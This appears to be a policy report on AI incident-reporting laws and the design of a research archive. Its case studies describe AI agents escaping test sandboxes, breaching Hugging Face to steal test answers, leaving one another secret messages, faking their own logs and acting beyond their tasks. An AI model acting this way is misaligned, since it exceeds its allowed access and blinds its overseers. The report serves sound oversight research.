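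California's archive could also miss reports that go to the federal government instead. Each state lets developers follow a federal standard for incident reporting in place of its own if state officials have approved that standard. In Illinois, the federal standard must also match the state's rules on risk assessment and audits, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. New York requires a copy of every report that a developer sends to federal officials under such a standard. California does not, so if it approved a federal standard, its office might receive no incident reports from the developers that followed it.

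### Federal proposals and voluntary guidance

Two members of Congress from opposing parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, soon after news of a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill would replace much of this state system. Any developer above 10^26 operations would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Theft of weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. These changes would fix the most obvious gaps in the state definition.

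In other respects the FRONTIER Act would collect no more than the states do. A report would have to give the date, why the event qualified and whether it involved internal use, and later regulation would set any further contents. The department could not demand documents or testimony to check a developer's report, and the bill provides no money for the new office that would receive the reports. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

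The bill departs from the reporting-first sequence because it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But incident reports from most developers would not automatically reach the Secretary. Only the outside organisations that assess the very largest companies would have a duty to refer such a danger.

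For now, the federal government relies on pressure and voluntary cooperation. In October 2026 the leaders of a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of the leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. Its warning therefore carries no penalty, although the government can put pressure on companies in other ways, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic.

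The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is closer to what researchers need. It covers both control incidents and near misses, which are events that "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming control incidents. The agencies tell developers to keep evidence, set severity scores, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance also applies to actions outside computing, such as an agent making unauthorised payments. However, the agencies leave severity scoring partly to future work, so each developer may use its own scale until then.

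The table applies the four definitions to invented events. The October guidance is voluntary, so a "yes" in its column means only that the event fits the definition.

| Event | State laws | EU code | FRONTIER Act (bill) | October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spy copies a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days | Yes, within 72 hours | No |
| A model escapes its test environment but does no damage | Only if it deceived its developer and showed a greater catastrophic risk | Probably not | Probably, within 72 hours | Yes |
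| An uninstructed model does $200 million of damage in a cyberattack | Probably not, unless it deceived its developer | Yes | Yes, if the developer lost control | Yes |
| Engineers stop an agent just before it escapes | No | Probably not | No | Yes, as a near miss |

The only voluntary scheme in the table therefore has the broadest definition of an incident. Developers that already keep careful records are the most likely to follow its guidance, so a rise in reports from one laboratory could mean either that its models have become more dangerous or that its staff have become better at noticing problems.

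Federal officials may also see test results that never enter a public record. CSIS reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for this pre-release access. These arrangements let the government run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's account, but companies can decline to take part.

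NIST is still working out how to share what developers report. In November it published the findings of a workshop with more than 400 participants, and they list information sharing among the areas for future work (NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026)).

### How close the laws come to a research archive

Researchers cannot use any of these official collections as an archive. The EU probably receives the best incident reports, with causes and follow-ups, but the AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information and gives outside researchers no right of access. The states' incident reports are less detailed and just as inaccessible. They resemble swap repositories more than TRACE, but there is usually no second report to check them against.

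The most useful material for outsiders is the safety frameworks, transparency reports and, from 2028, Illinois audits that developers have to publish. A university could collect these documents and track how companies' claims changed from one model to the next. But the documents would be spread across company websites, partly redacted and not based on common tests, and they would mainly cover models that companies had decided to release. Researchers could learn much less from them about what went wrong than about what developers say they do.

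New York has the clearest legal route to better reporting. Its new office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements without another vote in the legislature, including for information about what happened after a critical safety incident. It could use that power to require follow-up reports and publish them once the danger had passed, but the law does not require it to. The large developers that would have to write these reports will also pay the office's running costs.

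## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test of the reporting laws

The reporting laws had their first serious test in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. Only California's and the EU's laws had taken effect by then. Over the next three months, Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents of its own. As far as the public knows, neither company's incidents came to light through a report under California's SB 53.

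### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

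Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous AI agent, but the company could not identify the model behind it. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own network, and on 20 July its staff connected that activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

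The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so OpenAI took nine days to recognise the breach and one more to announce it. That is quick, but its staff had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first to late May, when a team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff let the test continue. A week later the agents caused an outage. Staff repaired the damaged system and resumed testing, but those in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant.

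The effect of a legal deadline would have depended on which of these dates counted as the discovery. If SB 53, which allows 15 days, had covered the breach, a discovery on 20 July would have made the report due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI had made the breach public. Counting from the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. New York's 72-hour limit, counted from the same alert, would have required a report by 30 June, early enough for officials to object. But the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have been reporting a near miss, which no state law covers. Staff who saw no reason to stop the test would probably not have thought of reporting it either.

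### Whether SB 53 covered the breach

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the breach with the states' shared definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the breach caused none. That left the category for models that deceive their developer, which requires an event to satisfy all three of its elements.

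The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents did bypass restrictions and try to pass a test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may simply have used every available means, and in July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence came in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, found in an investigation OpenAI had allowed that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Pho (2026) reported these findings in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

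The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this as clearly exempting the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading fits the wording of the law better. They argue that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

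The remaining element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. The breach did limited financial damage and hurt nobody, so it fell far short of a catastrophe as the law defines it. Arnold and Llerena add that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the risk somewhat. One could argue that the breach did satisfy this element, since OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" and evidence that agents could take dangerous actions nobody had directed.

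State officials decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report and METR and Redwood published their findings. The timing supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint, that the definition is circular. A developer must report an incident only if its model deceived it and increased the risk of catastrophe, but finding out whether either is true may take an investigation.

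OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI. It may have done so because the EU code defines an incident more broadly, or out of caution. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation of such an incident or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another.

METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI agreed to it, and OpenAI set the limits. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew and when. Prosecutors may learn more. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and California's has opened an investigation, and neither needed an incident report to act.

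### What Anthropic found in its old records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. By the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. It published its findings on 30 July.

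Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. An inspector who picked 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. Finding such events requires searching nearly all the runs, which is possible only if the developer has kept the records and has software that can read them.

Even that search was incomplete. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a later search of about 481 million transcripts found a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January and went unnoticed until August.

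The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were milder. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and used the real form on the State Department's website (Hoefer). It submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026), and the department processed none of them. The model that sent Philadelphia police the false tip about an unsolved murder was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). Neither event comes close to meeting the states' definition of a critical safety incident.

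The table shows how long the developer took to detect each incident and then to notify someone outside the company. Some figures are approximate because the companies gave only the month rather than an exact date.

| Incident | When it happened | From event to detection | From detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | From 11 July | 9 days | Up to 1 day |
| Three intrusions (Anthropic) | From April | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days |
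| Fourth intrusion (Anthropic) | January | About 7 months | At most 39 days |
| First visa application (Anthropic) | May | About 4 months | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Nineteen visa applications (Anthropic) | August | 1 to 2 months | 1 to 2 weeks |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 72 days | 9 days |

Most of the delay in every case came before detection. Philadelphia's police called the 81-day wait for news of the false tip "unacceptable", but Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 days. State deadlines run from discovery, so they would have affected only the shorter part of the delay. The developers also supplied the detection dates. OpenAI's delay after detection would be much longer if it were counted from May, when a team saw the warning signs.

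The victims were only a limited check on developers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems, but the organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs, and Philadelphia's police learned of the false tip from Anthropic. Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it, so the public knew about the attack for five days before learning of OpenAI's part in it.

Anthropic found its first three intrusions because OpenAI had made a public disclosure. If OpenAI had instead filed a confidential report in California, Anthropic would probably not have heard about it. This is one of the clearest benefits of disclosure in any of the cases, and like the savings from TRACE, it came from publication.

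Other incidents became public without the developer's help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). A month later, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

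These cases are too few to show how often models escape. Anthropic has the longest list of known incidents partly because it searched so many records, so the list is poor evidence that its models are more dangerous than others. All four of its intrusions happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to four separate failures. Other companies' silence is also weak evidence that they had no incidents. In July, KQED cautioned that Meta and several other developers might have had similar incidents without revealing them, and within weeks Meta disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems. However, a single case is enough to show that a legal definition can exclude an event that officials badly want to know about.

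### Proposals to repair the reporting laws

GovAI's brief of September 2026 makes seven recommendations, and most of them correspond to something that went wrong that summer. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI might then have had to report what its staff saw in May and June. But agents under test try forbidden things all the time, so officials could receive thousands of reports about attempts that came to nothing. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a short notice at first and a full account once they have dealt with the problem, and that they cover less urgent events in periodic reports.

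GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. State laws already require large developers to keep safety documents, but those documents would not have revealed a break-in that nobody had noticed. The records that mattered were transcripts of individual test runs. In a letter to Anthropic, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had also kept network logs of the tests and who was responsible for reviewing them. He said the company had not addressed this question before. Network logs are useful because they can contradict a transcript. Because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own logs, a rule on preserving data would also need to require a copy stored where the agents could not change it. The October federal guidance recommends such tamper-resistant logs.

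Independent investigations of serious incidents would address the restrictions that OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood if the law, rather than the developer, set the scope of the investigations. GovAI calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would help a victim in Hugging Face's position. GovAI also wants developers to draw up plans to fix their failures, and officials to check that the changes were made and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that reports will be unreliable until there are standards for writing them and for analysing incidents afterwards. They add that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and they see no reliable scientific solution to this yet.

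The hardest recommendation to design is a safe harbor, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some of the legal consequences. It responds to Hoefer's objection that a frank report can be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. OpenAI's experience suggests that the worry is real. The company conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which a plaintiff could cite, and an AI safety group has sued it over the breach. OpenAI published the report anyway, so legal risk does not always stop a developer from reporting. But, perhaps by coincidence, the subjects it withheld from METR and Redwood, its safeguards and its response, would matter most in a negligence case.

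An invented example shows how a safe harbor could encourage disclosure. A developer finds an old intrusion that the victim never noticed. Disclosing it will cost the developer 10 in legal claims, while hiding it will cost 30 if somebody finds out and nothing otherwise. Hiding it therefore has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. If a safe harbor cut the cost of disclosure to 5, that threshold would fall to one in six. The chance of exposure may well be lower than that when the victim has noticed nothing, so the safe harbor would work better alongside heavier penalties for concealment or stronger protection for whistleblowers.

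The same reasoning applies to a company's decision to search its records. Anthropic voluntarily searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, and each intrusion it found brought more criticism. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts that some companies in that position will prefer not to look. A duty to search old records after a serious incident elsewhere would remove that choice, but GovAI's list does not include one. A safe harbor could deprive victims of compensation and let a careless developer escape punishment by confessing promptly. GovAI proposes only to pilot one, which seems right given how little evidence there is on how far the protection should extend.

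### California's move from reporting to standards

In September 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker version of SB 1047, which he had vetoed a year earlier. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face breach that he believed the old bill would have covered the incident. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in saying so, and nobody can test the claim. Others were also dissatisfied with SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to toughen SB 53 (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

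In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that prepare for outside checks on AI. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. He then issued an executive order on 18 September that gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes to the law. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), the experts were to consider placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, requiring an emergency "kill switch", and redefining critical safety incidents to include loss of control, as in the Hugging Face attack.

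The recommendations came out on 18 November and went well beyond reporting. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Gillian Hadfield, one of the four expert advisers, had helped to propose a national registry of AI models in 2023. At that time, she and her co-authors saw no immediate need for other substantive requirements.

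The reports themselves seem to have played little part in the proposals for substantive rules, even though the proposals followed the reporting law by about 14 months, as in the reporting-first sequence. The incident that the governor named in his order was one that his own officials had said companies did not have to report. The first annual summary of California's archive is not due until January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services was consulted on the November recommendations and may have drawn on confidential filings, so the influence of those filings cannot be ruled out. But the governor's stated reasons were the escapes and attacks of recent months, many of which companies had made public.

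Public disclosure probably explains the timing of the executive order better than its content. The order came 64 days after Hugging Face's announcement, and the flash crash of 2010, another visible failure, had similarly prompted officials to move faster. Audits and shutdown powers were already in SB 1047. Other pressures to act included appeals from AI executives and a letter from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies who wanted development to slow down. Newsom was also in open conflict with the Trump administration and used both announcements to attack it for failing to regulate AI.

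SB 53 may still have contributed indirectly by setting a threshold to argue about, which a state with no reporting law would not have had. Officials had to apply the law's definition to a real event in public, and the result made the gap hard to deny.

In Washington, the same kind of disclosure led to a demand for more reports. The White House task force issued its warning about delayed notification on 9 October, the same day Anthropic told it about the visa applications. California's November proposals would also widen incident reporting, but they would add the new standards and shutdown powers at the same time, before anyone could see what the extra reports contained.

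## Designing the records and researcher access for an AI archive

A wider duty to report would help researchers only if they could connect each incident to a model and to the tests run on it. An archive could make this possible by putting the same model identifier on its records of models, tests and incidents. Reports on financial swaps lacked a reliable shared identifier for years, so regulators could count the same contract twice.

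| Record | Main fields | Who might confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Developer, model identifier, start and end dates, computing operations, hardware owner and location | A cloud provider, if the developer rents its chips |
| Evaluation | Test and its version, model version, safeguards on or off, effort spent, result, evaluator | An outside evaluator, if the developer used one |
| Incident | What happened and when, date of detection, severity, cause, fix | The victim, if there was one and it noticed |

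Linked records would let outsiders calculate rates as well as totals. Anthropic could work out how rarely its tests led to break-ins only because it had also kept records of the runs without break-ins.

The identifier has to refer to an exact version of a model. McKernon and colleagues note that GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI announced it, and that the name later covered at least fifty. To limit paperwork, they would generally require a full new entry only when a version exceeded earlier ones by about 20 per cent in size, computation, training data or dangerous abilities. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name. But a little extra training can change a model's behaviour a lot, so an evaluation record should include the exact version's name even if that version has no full entry.

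### Training runs and the computing threshold

Proposals differ on when a training record should begin. McKernon and colleagues would wait until just before public release, because earlier figures are less reliable and many models never reach the public. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that companies report the expected dates, computation and abilities before training starts. A short notice when training starts, which the developer corrects at the end, would largely address both concerns. A record that began only at release would miss models that a developer was still testing or using internally.

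The number of operations depends on four quantities:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation:

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

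That is just over the threshold of 10^26 in the American state laws. At 35 per cent utilisation, the same chips running for the same 100 days would total about 9.1 × 10^25, and the laws would not apply. The total reaches the threshold at about 38.6 per cent utilisation, and the utilisation figure comes from the developer's own measurements.

McKernon and colleagues would accept a reported total within 10 per cent of an independent estimate. That margin is fine for research but too wide for deciding who has to report. A developer whose true total was 1.04 × 10^26 could report 9.4 × 10^25 and stay within the margin. Officials could avoid the problem by asking for all four quantities and by requiring a basic record from a lower level, such as 8 × 10^25.

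Officials could find some errors by comparing the figures within a record. Belfield notes that a run's length, its computation, the size of its dataset and the model's expected abilities should be roughly in proportion. By a common rule of thumb, the first stage of training a language model takes about six operations per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data for each active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses when it runs). A model with one trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 1.02 × 10^26 operations. If the developer reported half as much, officials would have good reason to ask why. A much higher total might be legitimate, because the rule leaves out later training by trial and error. This check is better at finding careless errors than deliberate ones, because the developer supplies every number and can make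 them agree.

### What a cloud provider could confirm

A company that rents chips to the developer has its own records. McKernon and colleagues propose requiring developers to name any cloud provider they use. Officials could also ask the provider to report the rental under the same model identifier.

In the example, the provider's bill would show 30,000 chips for 100 days. If the developer had reported 25,000 chips, its total would be about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, but its chip count would not match the bill. But the provider may not know the utilisation. At full speed the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^26 operations, so the bill shows only that the run could have passed the threshold. Nobody would notice a false utilisation figure of 35 per cent without inspecting the developer's logs.

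Chip rentals also don't match training runs exactly. A developer may use some of its rented chips for experiments or to serve customers, or split one run between two providers. Officials would need reports from every large provider to notice that part of a run was missing, and they might get none from a provider abroad.

Some developers have no independent provider. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so both reports would come from the same company. Belfield mentions that satellite data can reveal a site's gas turbines or its connection to a nearby power plant. Such evidence might expose a large unreported cluster, but it could not show whether the cluster was training a model or handling customer requests. For these developers, an auditor with access to the logs is probably the only good substitute for an independent provider's report.

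Hardware location is the most disputed field. McKernon and colleagues oppose collecting it because a leaked list could guide saboteurs and spies. Belfield wants governments to know the location and owner of each cluster, partly to be confident that nobody is conducting a secret training run. He adds that the sites will become harder to hide as they grow. Researchers rarely need a street address. With a code for each cluster and its country, they could tell whether two runs shared hardware, and only the regulator would need to hold the address.

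### Evaluation results and the conditions of the test

An evaluation score means little unless the reader knows how the evaluator ran the test. A hypothetical model might complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten with its safeguards off. With them on, it refuses nine times out of ten, so it succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred. Some evaluators also allow several attempts and record a success if any succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

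| Chance of success | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 10% | 65% |
| Safeguards on | 1% | 10% |

One model can score anything from 1 to 65 per cent depending on how it is tested. A score of 10 per cent could come from a brief test without safeguards or a longer one with them. The effort field should record the number of attempts and the time, money and tools the evaluator used. The test version also matters because the test's designers may correct faulty questions or replace ones that have leaked into training data.

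Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report results from before and after they add safeguards. The first result estimates what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model or after getting past its safeguards. The second estimates what an ordinary customer could do. If a model is dangerous without safeguards but reliably refuses harmful requests with them, the developer may be able to offer it through a service it controls, but should keep the weights secure and unpublished. A model that has no dangerous abilities but rarely refuses harmful requests may be safe to release, though the results show that the developer needs to improve its safeguards before the next model.

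Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. On a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75 per cent. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests it was given, while o1 complied with only 10 to 15 per cent. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have judged the two models equally risky. The evidence is thin, since there were only 39 dangerous requests and o1 complied with four to six of them. The researchers also had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough that the models seldom refused.

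The archive should record more than whether a tested model's safeguards were on or off. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without reporting how often that version refused requests, and that Meta had described models as "without guardrails" although they still refused some requests. An archive could avoid this ambiguity by asking for the share of requests that the tested version refused.

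If a developer has shown that its model is harmless even without safeguards, testing it again with safeguards adds nothing to the case for releasing that model. Bowen and colleagues argue that the second test is still useful because it shows whether the safeguards are likely to work on a more capable successor. This argument is convincing for an archive, which exists to inform later decisions. However, some developers would have to build a version without safeguards specially for the test, and that version would itself be worth stealing.

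The comparison was also designed with human misuse in mind, but in the incidents of 2026 the important condition was often what a model could access, as with Anthropic's misconfigured tests. Evaluation records should therefore state which tools, networks and monitoring were in place, and whether anyone checked that they were.

### Incident records and the experience of nine industries

An incident record needs separate fields for the dates of the first warning, the recognition of the incident and the report, so that researchers can measure each delay. A single "date of discovery" would let the developer choose whichever date suited it in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where warning signs came weeks before anyone recognised the attack. The record also needs two severity fields, one for the harm that occurred and one for the harm that could plausibly have followed.

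The cause and the fix usually take longer to establish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that deadlines that assume the company has already found the root cause will produce premature and unreliable reports. The forum represents large AI developers, which naturally prefer longer deadlines, but an archive can address this concern without much loss. It could accept a short first notice and a full account later, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, and keep every version so readers could see what changed.

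Other industries have decades of experience with such reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine of them in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The paper reviews the literature and identifies seven ways reporting systems differ, such as who reports and whether reporters stay anonymous. It also classifies selected systems from each industry.

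Mandatory reporting generally applies to serious harm and can supply most of the reports a regulator receives. By one estimate, manufacturers file 90 per cent of the reports in MedWatch, a US Food and Drug Administration database, because the law requires them to. Voluntary channels are better suited to near misses, which are far more common than serious harm. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent had caused major harm.

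The best-known voluntary reporting channel is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but it has NASA, which has no power to punish them, run the system. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally cannot use a report against the person who sent it. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railway regulator copied it, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

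Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave like airlines. Competition discourages them from sharing technical details, and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum. The forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements but gives no examples that outsiders could check, and the information does not reach independent researchers.

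The forum also wants near-miss reporting to stay voluntary, and fears that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. The railway scheme shows the risk of relying on goodwill alone. There are so few frontier developers that a single refusal could leave a large gap in the record. A safer design would make reporting of serious incidents mandatory, as the existing laws do. It would also require developers at least to keep records of near misses, which they could then send to a body with no power to punish.

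Exemptions need as much care as the main definition. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari on American laws that require companies to notify state attorneys general of data breaches. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 per cent on average where such laws applied. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about breaches fell by a further 13 per cent in states that closed this loophole. This is rare evidence that a reporting duty can reduce harm, but attorneys general can also sue, so companies may have been responding to that threat rather than to anything they learned from reports.

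The nine-industry study can help in designing an AI archive, but it cannot settle whether AI needs one. Wei and Heim chose industries that already had well-developed reporting, and they did not weigh its benefits against its costs or compare it with other kinds of oversight. They also interviewed nobody, looked only at the United States and left out attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of model weights.

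### Three levels of access

Different readers need different parts of the archive. A workable division would have three tiers.

| Tier | Records | What readers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Models and developers, names of tests, broad results, summaries of resolved incidents | Check companies' public claims and follow major trends |
| Vetted researchers in a secure setting | Linked records of training, tests and incidents, including near misses | Compare models, calculate incident rates, look for repeated causes |
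| Regulator only | Hardware addresses, working methods of attack, incidents still under investigation | Verify reports and respond to dangers |

In a secure setting, researchers analyse the data on a system that the archive controls, and staff check the results before releasing them. This tier matters most for the reporting-first approach because it would bring in researchers who could find patterns that officials had missed.

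The EU has been trying to create such a tier for online platforms. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to the data of the largest platforms and search engines. Since 2023 they have been able to ask the companies directly for public data, and since October 2025 they have also been able to apply to a national regulator for internal data. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, most often Ireland, decides whether the researchers qualify.

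By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications for internal data and were still assessing all of them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An official told MLex, a news service on regulation, that the process was improving after a difficult start (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Four months later regulators had still approved none, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search*).

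Eleven months is too short to call the system a failure, but the conditions help explain the delay. Bruns lists a data management plan, a privacy impact assessment, compliance with international security standards and a separate application for each platform. Researchers must also specify data they have never seen, and *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that they may not know enough about a platform's internal data to do so precisely. Platforms must publish data catalogues to help, but Bruns describes these as highly superficial so far.

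Funding is another obstacle. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that funders often expect researchers to have access to the data before applying for a grant, but researchers need a grant to pay for the long application for data access. This affects young and independent researchers most.

Access to public data has been easier to obtain but unreliable. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and data that can differ from what ordinary users see. Platforms decide much of this themselves. The Commission has enforced the rules on public data, and fined X in its first decision against a company under the Act.

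The Digital Services Act now covers an AI product, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers might use Article 40 to study how ChatGPT affects people in the EU, but it would be an indirect way to learn about training runs or laboratory tests.

An AI archive could avoid several of these problems because a public body would hold the data and every record would have the same fields. It could publish its full list of fields with invented sample records, so that researchers could write their analysis before they applied. It could offer one standard dataset, much as FINRA did with its historical file of bond trades, and vet researchers once instead of examining each request from scratch. A deadline for decisions and a small grant for successful applicants would also help.

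Article 40's independence rule would need some adjustment. It requires researchers to be free of commercial interests, but many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or received money from one. A strict ban would exclude much of the available expertise. The archive could instead publish researchers' ties to developers and bar researchers from records about companies that had recently paid them.

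### What secrecy would cost researchers

Developers' most likely objection is that the archive would reveal trade secrets. Rivals could use the length and size of a training run to estimate a company's costs and guess its release dates. The archive could publish such figures late or in broad ranges, but ranges would hide modest gains in efficiency, and after a year's delay most of the models described would already have been replaced. McKernon and colleagues would also ask for the amount and type of training data but not, at first, its sources. Without the sources, researchers could not tell whether a model's training data included the answers to a test.

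Some technical details are dangerous regardless of who owns them. An incident report might contain the exact instructions that made a model help with a weapon. The regulator could withhold those instructions but let vetted researchers see the type of failure and how often it occurred. The researchers could not then reproduce the result and would have to trust whoever had reproduced it. The regulator could release the instructions once the developer had fixed the fault. But Wei and Heim note that harmful behaviour in a model is often probabilistic and harder to remove than an ordinary software flaw. Details of the faults that are hardest to fix, which researchers have most reason to study, might therefore stay secret the longest.

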